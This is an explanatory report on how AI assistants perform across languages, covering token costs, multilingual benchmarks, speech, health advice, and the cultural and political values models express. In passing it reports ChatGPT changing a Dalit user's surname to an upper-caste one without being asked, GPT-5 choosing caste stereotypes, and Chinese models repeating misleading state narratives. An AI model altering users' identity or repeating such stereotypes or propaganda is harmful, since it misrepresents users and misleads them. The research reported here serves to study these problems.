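Somide treats the ratio of tokens per word as the ratio of costs, which exaggerates the disadvantage of languages with long words. The Zulu word *ngiyakuthanda* means "I love you". If it took five tokens and the three English words took one each, Zulu would need five times as many tokens per word but only 1.7 times as many for the same message. Amharic needs 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English, so its speakers are certainly at a disadvantage, but their costs are probably less than 7.4 times as high.

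Developers could reduce these differences. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 needs only a third as many tokens for Amharic as OpenAI's tokeniser does, probably because its vocabulary includes far more of the Ethiopic script. In *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) describe a tokeniser with a vocabulary the same size as GPT-4o's that needs 72% fewer tokens for Odia and 6% fewer for English. They work for Havon AI, the Mumbai company that developed it, but they have published the code and counts for their comparison of existing tokenisers, so others can check that comparison. They have not yet tested a language model trained with their tokeniser, and fewer tokens do not guarantee better answers.

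A fixed vocabulary size also forces trade-offs between languages. Arimbur and colleagues gave more training text to the languages in which their tokeniser still did worse than GPT-4o's. Their tokeniser then overtook GPT-4o's in 33 of those languages but fell behind it in eight others. A larger vocabulary eases the trade-off but makes the model bigger.

#### Who pays for the extra tokens

Companies and charities that build services on someone else's model usually pay by the token. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a customer-service chat on GPT-5 mini, a cheap model from 2025, would cost about 9 paise in English, 15 in Hindi and 47 in Odia. The same English chat on GPT-4o would cost 57 paise, so the choice of model can affect the cost more than the language does.

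Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria, needs about 35% more tokens per word than English. Exchange rates can affect the price of a service as much. By Somide's figures, a dollar cost about 900 naira in January 2024 and 1,361 in June 2026, which raised the naira price of a service charged in dollars by about half.

A model produces its answer one token at a time, so the extra tokens also make answers slower. At 50 tokens a second, an answer that takes five seconds in English takes about eight in Hindi and 25 in Odia.

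Writing in Hindi costs users nothing extra if their free tier counts messages, or if it allows unlimited everyday text chats, as ChatGPT's now does. The developer bears the extra cost, but users still wait longer for answers. They may also notice a difference in long conversations, because a model can process only a certain number of tokens at once, known as its context window. A window that holds 100 pages of English holds the equivalent of about 64 pages in Hindi and 20 in Odia. If a developer limited free use by tokens or computing time, an Odia speaker would reach the limit sooner than an English speaker.

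An Odia speaker costs more to serve than an American and probably brings in less advertising revenue, so developers have an incentive to give Odia speakers shorter answers or a weaker model. There is no sign that any large developer does this based on language.

Somide found no relationship between token counts in 15 African languages and GPT-4o's scores on three tests. Wolof uses the Latin alphabet and needs only 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English, yet GPT-4o averaged 37% in it, compared with 59% in Amharic and 74% in Swahili. Somide attributes the low Wolof score to the model being trained on very little Wolof text, which is plausible, but the comparison did not measure training text.

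### Translated school questions

MMLU is a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school maths to medicine and law. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it tested the model on machine translations of these questions. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English, 78.5% in Swahili, 73.2% in Bengali and 62% in Telugu. Bad translation may have caused some of the difference.

OpenAI later paid professional translators to put the exam into 14 languages. In August 2025, GPT-5, using extended reasoning, scored about 90% in Hindi, 89% in Bengali, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, compared with 91% in Spanish. By that November, OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) described the translated exam as "saturated", meaning the best models all scored so highly that the exam could barely distinguish between them.

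Free users mostly got GPT-5's faster version, which answered without extended reasoning. It scored about 66% in Yoruba, 14 points below the reasoning version. The difference was four points in Hindi and less than three in Spanish. Both versions are now out of date, but the pattern suggests that giving free users a better version could most help those whose languages the models handle worst.

The newest scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. Global MMLU covers 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, using a mix of professional, volunteer and machine translation. MILU covers English and ten Indian languages, with questions that draw on local culture. Sonnet 5 is a cheaper model, the kind developers tend to use for free tiers.

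| Average score | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global MMLU | 94.0% | 92.5% | 89.0% |
| MILU | 93.0% | 92.1% | 89.3% |

Fable 5.1's 94% is close to the highest meaningful score, because Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of the English questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. Sonnet 5 scores a little lower, with 11 mistakes per 100 questions compared with Fable 5.1's six. Anthropic ran the models at their maximum effort setting, so the difference might be larger for someone who gets quick answers on a free tier.

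An average score can also hide poor performance in some languages. If Fable 5.1 scored 95% in English, an average of 94% could mean a gap of about one point in every other language, or no gap in most and a gap of 14 points in Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language but does not give a score for each.

### Local exams and cultural knowledge

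MILU takes many of its questions from regional and state exams in India, on subjects such as local history, festivals and law. GPT-4o, the best model when the test appeared in late 2024, averaged less than 75%, so the rise to 93% in under two years is large. Another test, INCLUDE, uses questions originally written in 44 languages for academic and professional exams, rather than translations from English. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.5% on INCLUDE, only 2.7 points below its score on Global MMLU. The two tests differ in languages and difficulty, but the result suggests that the leading models know a good deal beyond American textbooks.

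OpenAI designed IndQA to test knowledge that exams leave out, since exams mostly cover facts already written down. The company worked with 261 Indian experts, including poets, journalists and a chess grandmaster, to produce 2,278 questions in 12 languages on subjects such as food, religion and everyday life. The experts wrote each question in the language it would be asked in, then reviewed each other's work. For each question, they listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. A language model checks an answer against the list, and the score is the share of available points the answer earns.

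The best models earned about a third of the points when IndQA came out. But OpenAI had kept only questions that most of its strongest models failed, so the low scores do not show that an assistant gets most questions about Indian culture wrong. This selection may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage compared with its rivals' models. Each language has different questions, so a lower score in Odia than in Hindi would not show that a model's Odia is worse. IndQA is useful mainly for comparing successive models.

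A test with the same questions in every language would measure gaps better. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) has 3,471 questions about India in each of 20 languages. AI agents did most of the work to produce them, while people made the judgements. Another language model, Google's fairly small Gemma 3 12B, grades the answers, alongside two methods that match words. Gemma may make more mistakes in less common languages, which would distort the comparison.

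Indian developers have not settled on a common test. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Sarvam AI has reported MILU results for one of its models, but for the larger Sarvam 105B it has reported only the results of a human preference test. BharatGen has evaluated its latest model on a different cultural test and on questions translated from English. A government that wants to know whether a domestic model answers better in Kannada than the free version of Gemini would have to run its own comparison.

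### African languages

*AfroBench* (2023) combines 22 existing and new collections of test questions, covering 15 kinds of task in 64 languages. It found large performance gaps between English and African languages, though the gaps were smaller for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro than for open models. Systems trained for a single task still beat all the general models. These results are now dated, but no newer test of comparable breadth seems to have replaced them.

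The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested models on a shorter version of AfroBench, with seven tasks in 14 languages. All the models, including the already old GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, did better on average in English than in the African languages. Gemini 2.0 could identify the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda or Amharic about as well as in English, but the models had much more trouble translating into African languages. Choosing a topic from a list takes far less command of a language than writing in it, so an assistant may understand a question in Zulu well and still give an awkward or misleading answer in Zulu.

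GPT-4o's scores also varied widely among African languages. On school maths problems, it got 75% right in Swahili but only 24% in Wolof and 27% in Twi, a major language of Ghana. In Lingala, it scored 33% on a reading task with three possible answers, no better than guessing. Current models are much better, but a single figure for "African languages" is still likely to be misleading.

Cultural questions with pictures have proved especially difficult. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) contains 7,500 question-and-answer pairs created by native speakers in 15 languages, with matching English versions. Open-weight models got almost none right when the questions were in an African language and there was no list of choices. The models also did significantly worse than in English on control questions that needed little cultural knowledge, so unfamiliarity with local life was only part of the problem. ChatGPT and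 Gemini would probably do better than these models.

### Mixed languages and dialects

Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters and mix it with English, a style known as Hinglish. Arimbur and colleagues studied 13,732 social media posts and found that, with GPT-4o's tokeniser, Hinglish takes 1.28 times as many tokens as an English translation, while formal written Hindi takes 1.57 times as many. Hinglish takes more tokens than English partly because the posts contain 8% more words than the translations.

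A tokeniser made for India doesn't always suit how Indians type. The tokeniser in Sarvam AI's first model was among the most efficient at Hindi in Devanagari script but the least efficient of the nine tested at Hinglish. The tokenisers in its later models do much better.

Token counts don't measure whether an assistant understands Hinglish, which has no standard spelling. People write the word for "no" as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nai*, for example. IndQA includes questions in Hinglish, which improves on tests that contain only formal language. A better check would be to give an assistant the same request in English, formal Hindi and several ordinary spellings of Hinglish, and compare the answers.

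Neither MILU nor IndQA covers Bhojpuri, which about 50 million Indians named as their mother tongue in the 2011 census. The translated sentences used for counting tokens include Bhojpuri but leave out Bodo, Dogri and Konkani, which are all official languages of India. Many Bhojpuri speakers can use an assistant in Hindi, so they may lose less than people with no second language. But those with little schooling could still find a formal Hindi answer hard to follow, and they are among the people free access is supposed to help.

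### Speech

Someone who can't read or type comfortably needs an assistant that works by voice. Many voice services turn speech into text, pass the text to a language model and read its answer aloud. Even a model that works well in Swahili can still give the wrong answer if the speech recogniser gets the name of a medicine wrong. Some newer assistants process sound directly, but developers still need recordings in each language to train them.

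On sentences read aloud from a script, OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser, released in 2022, got about 4% of words wrong in English and 39% in Swahili. In November 2025 Meta released an open system for more than 1,600 languages and reported that it got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them. If 10% of characters were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 40% of five-letter words would contain an error, but real errors tend to cluster, so fewer words would be affected.

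Tests with people reading aloud carefully in quiet rooms also make speech recognition look easier than it is. A farmer may call from a noisy market, switch languages mid-sentence or speak with an accent that is rare in the training recordings. An ordinary phone line also removes some of the sound. Someone using an app can often see the transcript and correct it, but a caller to a phone service such as Ask Viamo Anything cannot.

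*Afri-MCQA* found significant gaps between English and African languages in both speech and text, and open-weight models failed almost completely on spoken open-ended questions. Native speakers recorded the questions, so the results are more relevant to real users than a test with synthetic voices. An assistant that does well on Global MMLU, which tests only text, may still be of little use to someone who relies on speech.

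### Health and farming advice

In *Better to Ask in English* (2023), Jin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The answers were about 18% less correct in the other three languages than in English, and less consistent when the researchers repeated a question. ChatGPT's free tier used GPT-3.5 at the time, so the study gives a fair picture of what free users got in 2023, but it is a poor guide to current assistants.

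Later evidence is more encouraging. In a study from Rwanda, published in *Nature Health* in early 2026, several language models and local clinicians answered questions from community health workers. Expert raters preferred the models' answers, and the best models did well in Kinyarwanda, though not quite as well as in English. This seems to conflict with GiveDirectly's finding that its assistant was often poor in Kinyarwanda, but the charity's users sent WhatsApp messages about all sorts of problems, which are probably harder to understand than a health worker's question. Raters can also be wrong about which advice would help a patient, as the trial in Kano showed.

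Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and that Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, scored 59.2%. The conversations include many languages, but Anthropic gives only overall scores, so the results do not show whether the advice is as safe for a patient who writes in Hausa as for one who writes in English.

Direct evidence is even scarcer for farming. Somide estimated what a farm-advice service would cost in different African languages but did not test the advice. Much of the risk is that fluent answers may get local details wrong. In much of Bihar, for example, a *bigha* of land is nearly twice as large as in West Bengal. An assistant could recommend the right amount of pesticide per hectare in perfect Hindi but convert it using the wrong state's *bigha*, leading the farmer to use roughly twice or half the intended amount.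 Agricultural advisers could test for such mistakes cheaply by collecting a few hundred questions from farmers in each district and checking every dose and unit in the assistant's answers.

### Safety in different languages

Developers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests and to respond carefully to people in distress. If most of that training is in English, the safeguards may work less well in other languages. Public AI institutes from several countries have tested models together in about ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. They found that safeguards were generally somewhat less reliable outside English, though results varied by language and kind of harm. They also found that people who knew the language needed to check the automated grading, which makes thorough testing slow and expensive for small languages.

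*Inspect India Evals* (2026) tested five open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models. The models did well on several safety tasks but worse on social bias specific to India, Indian cultural knowledge and reasoning in Indian languages. These results would be expected if developers had concentrated on harms familiar in the United States, since a model that avoids racial stereotypes in English can still repeat caste stereotypes in Hindi.

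An assistant also needs local knowledge to respond safely. If someone in Lucknow writes in Hindi about suicide, an American helpline number is no use, even if the answer is sympathetic. India's Tele-MANAS service answers calls in Hindi and many other Indian languages on 14416. Testers could fairly easily check whether each assistant gives Indian users that number on both its free and paid plans.

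## Whose values the models express

An assistant that writes good Hindi may still answer questions about marriage, religion or duty to parents much as an educated American would. People who call free assistants a form of colonialism expect this, and the evidence partly supports them. When researchers give models survey questions without naming a country, most models answer more like people in the United States than like people in Egypt or Myanmar. But Chinese models lean the same way, and models, wherever they were built, answer a good deal differently from the people of any country.

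Much of the confusion about models' values comes from mixing up four things. A default answer is the answer a model gives when the user doesn't mention a country. Describing a culture means predicting how its members would answer, such as what most Jordanians would say. Advice is what the model recommends to a user who has a decision to make. The model's effect is whether users write, think or act differently after using it. The same model could describe Jordanian opinion accurately, give a secular answer by default, advise a Jordanian user to respect her parents' wishes, and have no effect on her own opinions.

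### How values get into a model

A model picks up attitudes first from its training text. If most of the pages it learns from treat an arranged marriage as something to escape, it will tend to continue a story about one the same way. English dominates the web, and although many Indians and Nigerians write in English, much of the advice online comes from elsewhere. Jeripity Venkata points to self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, which lean heavily towards individual choice (*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, 2026).

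In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied a model from Anthropic, where they worked. The model's raters were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. OpenAI hired more widely for its early use of human feedback, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. It employed about 40 contractors, and among those who answered a voluntary survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans.

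OpenAI wrote the instructions and chose contractors partly for how closely their ratings matched those of its own researchers, so the model did not simply absorb the values of its Filipino and Bangladeshi raters. A rater in Dhaka who would tell a son to obey his father still has to rate answers by the company's standards, often for low pay.

Developers also write rules for how their models should respond. Anthropic trained the model in Durmus and colleagues' study on a short list of principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some encouraging perspectives from outside the United States. The model's answers were still closest to those of Americans and other Westerners. The amount of human feedback used in training made little difference to which countries' people the model's answers resembled, which suggests that the training text mattered more.

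Later training can still change a model's values a lot. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. Every model's values shifted, but in different directions. Early versions of Meta's Llama moved well away from the average human respondent's values, while Alibaba's Qwen moved almost straight towards them. The developer's choice of examples and goals evidently matters, as well as the text the model first learned from.

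The last influence is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before each conversation. Users normally don't see it, but it can set the tone, list forbidden subjects and state where the user lives. The company can change it overnight without retraining the model. Researchers often test models through the developer interface with no system prompt, as Jeripity Venkata did, so users of the free app may get somewhat different answers.

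### Measuring values with a survey

Most researchers use questions from the World Values Survey. Its latest completed round, from 2017 to 2022, covered 66 countries and territories with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Researchers give the model a question with its answer options and record the reply. To get a spread of answers, they can read the probability that the model assigns to each option, ask the question many times, or have the model state a percentage for each option. They then measure how much this spread differs from the answers people gave in each country.

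Suppose the question is whether adult children should live near their parents. The figures here are invented:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Country B | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Model | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

A common measure, the Wasserstein distance, counts how many answers would have to move, and by how many steps, to turn one row into another. It is easiest to calculate from running totals, adding up each row from the left. In country A, 50% chose the first option, 80% chose one of the first two and 95% chose one of the first three. The model's running totals are 10%, 50% and 90%. The differences are 40, 30 and 5 points, which add up to 75, or an average of 0.75 steps per answer. The largest possible move is three steps, so dividing by three gives a distance of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

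For country B, the differences are 0, 20 and 20 points and the distance is 0.13, so the model is closer to country B on this question. A researcher repeats the calculation for a hundred or more questions and averages the results. Some researchers instead report closeness, which is one minus the distance, or 0.75 and 0.87 here. Durmus and colleagues used another measure, which ignores the order of the options, so "agree" is as far from "strongly agree" as "strongly disagree" is.

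A model that gives only one answer to each question cannot reach a distance of zero. In country A, it would get closest by always answering "agree" or always answering "strongly agree", and either would leave a distance of 0.25. Some of the distance researchers report therefore reflects disagreement among a country's people.

A small distance from the national average is not necessarily good. In a country where most people hold a prejudice, a model would get closer to the average by expressing it.

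Ten of the survey's questions are also used to draw a well-known map of the world's cultures. They cover subjects such as the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people, and whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to these questions, according to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026). Two models at the same point on the map can therefore differ a lot in their answers.

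### Early findings

Durmus and colleagues asked Anthropic's model 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They were also much more concentrated on a single option than any population's. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

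Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's on average, but sometimes produced a caricature. About 31% of Russians, and a similar share of Americans, told Pew that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of under 1% by default and 74% when asked how a Russian would reply. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

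In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Yan Tao, Olga Viberg and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the cultural map. All five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to a summary in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). Naming a country in the prompt brought the later models' answers closer to those of its population for 71% to 81% of countries. For the rest, it did not help or moved the answers further away.

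### Default answers from newer models

Newer models still lean Western. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared the answers of eight models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, with those of people in 66 countries on 144 questions. GPT-5 was closest on average, with a score of 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and Chile but 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar.

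Part of this difference comes from the countries themselves. A model that gave the world's average answer to every question would also look closer to some populations than to others. Liu and colleagues checked for this and found that DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States as the world average was. It was closer than the average to some rich countries and further from most other countries, including Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. It was also further than the average from Chile, despite Chile's high score, so a simple ranking of countries can be misleading.

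Results on the cultural map are similar. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five open-weight models to answer as people in 234 occupations, without naming a country. Answers for social workers and designers fell close to Protestant Europe, those for auditors and intelligence analysts nearer to East Asia, and those for clergy nearer to the English-speaking countries. Most fields of work fell within a fairly narrow, Western-leaning part of the map. When Greco and colleagues gave their model no persona, its answers fell on the secular, self-expressive side.

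Even when a model's values are closest to those of Americans, they may not be very close. Zhang and colleagues scored 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents on ten basic values, such as tradition, security and self-direction. The models' scores clustered tightly, away from those of every national population. Most models were further from their nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other.

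The method may have exaggerated that gap, because Zhang and colleagues put their questions to the models in 625 scenarios that varied things like economic hardship and social pressure, while the human respondents answered a survey. But one would expect the models to cluster tightly if developers all train them to be agreeable, tolerant and keen on personal growth, since every country also has people without those traits.

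### Describing a country and adapting to it

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful recent test of country prompts, reported in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They asked four models 101 questions in seven languages and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries, including India, Kenya and Egypt. Each model answered in English with no country named, then under four other conditions. The table shows how far each condition moved the answers towards those of the real population. A negative number means they moved away.

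| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in English, no country named | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| User says "I am from" the country | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| Model answers as if from the country | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| Model predicts what someone there would say | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

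The gap between GPT-5.4's answers and national opinion shrank by about a fifth when the model had to predict other people's answers, but hardly at all when a user mentioned where they were from. The model evidently has information about national opinion that it does not use in ordinary replies. This does not establish that it should use that information, since an Indian user who asks for the model's view has not asked what the average Indian thinks.

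Predictions improved most for Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the default answers were already more accurate. All four models did best on religion and much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted that Indians would report far more trust than they did. Under some prompts, Gemini's scores leave out about a fifth of the questions, largely because it refused to answer them, especially in Arabic.

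The models seem to represent a country's broad reputation more accurately than its politics. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a related weakness in the models it tested, which placed all countries close together, near the middle of almost every scale, and so understated how much Nigeria and Germany differ.

Researchers disagree about whether prompting a model in a country's own language brings its answers closer to the views of people there. Wedgwood and colleagues found almost no benefit, as Durmus and colleagues had before them. Liu and colleagues found that it improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues asked the models for percentages and gave them five examples. Asking for percentages in Chinese may prompt a model to estimate the views of Chinese people. Someone who just asks a question in Hindi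 is using the model more as Wedgwood and colleagues did.

Regional models did not do better. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Airavata, a small Hindi model, on Indian opinion. Its predictions improved on the English default by 0.031, about as much as Claude's, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4 and 0.108 for Gemini. The answers from Jais, a small Arabic model, moved further from Arab opinion when it was prompted to predict that opinion. A larger national model might do better, but building a model locally evidently does not guarantee that it will predict local opinion well.

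#### Applying Sri Lankan values

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could apply a country's values to particular situations. They surveyed 205 Sri Lankans in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 possible values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. They then wrote 1,000 questions, each with two statements, and asked the models which statements were justifiable.

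Google's open-weight Gemma 4 got about 95% right in both English and Sinhala, and DeepSeek-V3 got 93% in English and 90% in Sinhala. Llama 3.3 got 81% in English but 64% in Sinhala, and Cohere's Command R got 71% in English but 29% in Sinhala. A small Qwen model improved from 49% to 80% in Sinhala after extra training on Sri Lankan examples and general Sinhala text.

These scores measure ability, not which values a model favours when nobody asks about Sri Lanka. Many of the 40 values, such as health, generosity and responsibility, are popular almost everywhere, and asking about Sri Lankan rather than universal values made little difference. The test may therefore measure command of Sinhala and ordinary moral sense more than knowledge of Sri Lanka. The respondents were online volunteers, and the questions leave out Tamil, the first language of a large minority.

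### The objection from wording and order

Critics of the survey method say models don't have stable opinions to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Neither change affects the meaning, yet on a scale from 0 to 1 the answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

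If reversing the options in the invented example above changed the model's answers to 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%, its distance from country A would fall from 0.25 to 0.03, and its distance from country B would rise from 0.13 to 0.35. The closest country would change from B to A, so a researcher who tried only one order could name the wrong country.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a widely reported claim that GPT-4o valued people's lives differently depending on their nationality. The original test forced the model to choose between people from two countries. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when they did the same, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it every time.

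They then told the models to answer as people from 15 countries. The models' answers were about six times as far from real people's answers as the countries' answers were from each other, or about twice as far with a prompt optimised on real survey answers. On this measure, Brazil's average answers would be a better guide to Indian opinion than the answers of a model told to respond as an Indian, though some of the models' distance from real people probably comes from comparing a model's individual choices with national averages, which tend to be near the middle of the scale.

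The objection invalidates some findings but not others. Small differences between models or countries deserve little weight. Liu and colleagues' scores for the United States and Chile differ by only 0.002, which is too little to rank the two countries. The same goes for Claude's gains of 0.018 and 0.019 under different country prompts.

The lean towards secular values has held up much better. Researchers have found it by reading probabilities, asking for percentages and placing models on the cultural map. In the map studies, Yan Tao's team and Eren and colleagues averaged over several wordings. The lean is also large. When GPT-5.4 switched from its default to predicting local opinion, its answers about religion moved 0.384 closer to the real average. Its default answers must therefore have been at least 0.384 from that average, which is more than three times the standard deviation between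 countries that Khan and colleagues used as their yardstick.

The advantage of prediction over role-play also seems real for some models. Prediction did better in all 13 countries for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 for Qwen. For Claude it did better in seven, about what would be expected by chance.

### Chinese and American models

If models simply reflected the country that made them, DeepSeek and Qwen should be closer to Chinese opinion than GPT-5 is. Liu and colleagues' closeness scores for China show nothing of the kind:

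| | English, no country named | Chinese, no country named | English, answering as a Chinese person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (United States) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 (United States) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 (China) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

In English, both Chinese models were closer to Germans, at 0.85, than to the Chinese. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek's chat model and Moonshot's Kimi K2 were about as far from the average human respondent as GPT-4o and GPT-5. Models from the same country could differ more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than twice as far from the average respondent as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and ByteDance's Doubao was much closer than DeepSeek's model.

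Czolgowski and Iyasele reached a similar result with three small models from the United States, Poland and China. None favoured its home country, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on Chinese people. But they used only one question, on the importance of God, and substituted Slovaks for Poles, whom the latest survey had not covered. Their attempt to correct the Polish model showed that a correction for one population can make a model worse for another. Extra training reduced its errors on the groups it had described worst, who were American, but older Chinese people then became its worst-described group.

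Chinese and American developers train their models on much of the same web text and probably reward similar ideas of a polite, helpful answer. This may be why the models resemble each other on family and religion. The models differ more on politics. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models commonly avoid subjects such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, or give the official line on them. In 2025 a US government testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese official narratives about four times as often as American models. The centre has a national interest in the comparison, but anyone can check the pattern by asking the models about these subjects.

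An African user who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek may therefore get a different account of Taiwan and much the same view of marriage.

### Advice on personal dilemmas

Few people ask an assistant survey questions, so its advice matters more than its survey answers. Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, set in ten countries, and asked what the person should do. In one, parents press the user to marry someone they have chosen. In another, a husband expects his wife to give up her career. Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

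Jeripity Venkata concluded that the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values on average, with gaps of 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the exception, because the models seemed to treat Japanese users as more group-minded than they are.

These gaps are unreliable because the audit estimates local values from World Values Survey questions, several of which do not match their labels. The question used for divorce is about respect for authority, the one for women's careers is about confidence in universities, and the one for obedience is about whether men make better business executives. This mismatch could well explain the Japanese result. Japan got the highest possible score for accepting divorce, but the answers behind that score showed how few Japanese people want more respect for authority.

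The scores for the advice itself do not depend on those questions, and they suggest the models did adapt. Replies in English with no country named averaged 4.23. Replies in Hindi averaged 3.15. When the user also mentioned being from India, the average was 2.93, close to the middle of the scale. Replies to Nigerians who named their country averaged 3.78, and replies in Portuguese to Brazilians who named theirs averaged 4.27.

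Even these scores need caution, because the scoring models were given the user's country and might have marked the same reply differently for an Indian and an American. They also agreed with each other only moderately. In addition, most of the dilemmas make clear what the user wants. Encouraging someone to see a therapist after a year of anxiety and a doctor's recommendation is sensible medical advice, but it counts as individualist if the family objects. To check the scores, people from each country would need to judge the replies without knowing which user they were for.

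### Caste

A national average can hide the groups that an assistant treats worst. Khyati Khandelwal and colleagues built Indian-BhED, a set of sentences for testing stereotypes about caste and religion, and in 2023 found strong bias in most of the models they tried. Each caste item is a sentence with two possible completions. In one, a clever man is either a Brahmin, from the top of the traditional hierarchy, or a Dalit, from the groups treated as untouchable.

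When *MIT Technology Review* ran the test on GPT-5 in 2025, the model chose the stereotype in 80 of 105 sentences. The older GPT-4o had refused to complete 42% of them. Khan and colleagues' objection to forced choices applies here, because a model may pick a stereotype when it has only two options and never mention caste otherwise, although GPT-4o's refusals show that a model can decline to choose.

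Testing models with open-ended writing avoids this problem. Agrima Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about weddings and other life events in India. The model made the characters Hindu and upper-caste far more often than their share of the population would suggest, even when the prompt encouraged variety. The magazine also described a sociologist, Dhiraj Singha, who asked ChatGPT to polish a fellowship application. It changed his surname to Sharma, which is associated with privileged castes, although he had not asked about caste. Surveys of values would not reveal this kind of error, though a single case cannot show how often it happens.

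These tests used models that OpenAI has since replaced. The caste prejudice they found does not fit a simple account of Western values spreading outwards, because it is Indian and probably entered the models through text that Indians wrote.

### Real conversations and effects on users

Most of the values that models express in real conversations are fairly bland. Researchers at Anthropic used an automated system to examine 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025, and found that about 308,000 involved subjective judgement. The most common values in Claude's replies included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of the subjective conversations and resisted them in 3%. The researchers did not compare countries, so they could not show whether an Indian and an American with the same problem got different advice.

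For the PRISM project (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 models and rate the answers. The models' ranking depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. A developer that relies on raters from one country could therefore choose a different model than people elsewhere would. But many of the participants lived in Britain or the United States, and few came from low-income countries.

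The best evidence of an effect on users comes from a writing experiment. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 118 people, about half in India and half in the United States. They wrote short English texts about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote without AI help, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

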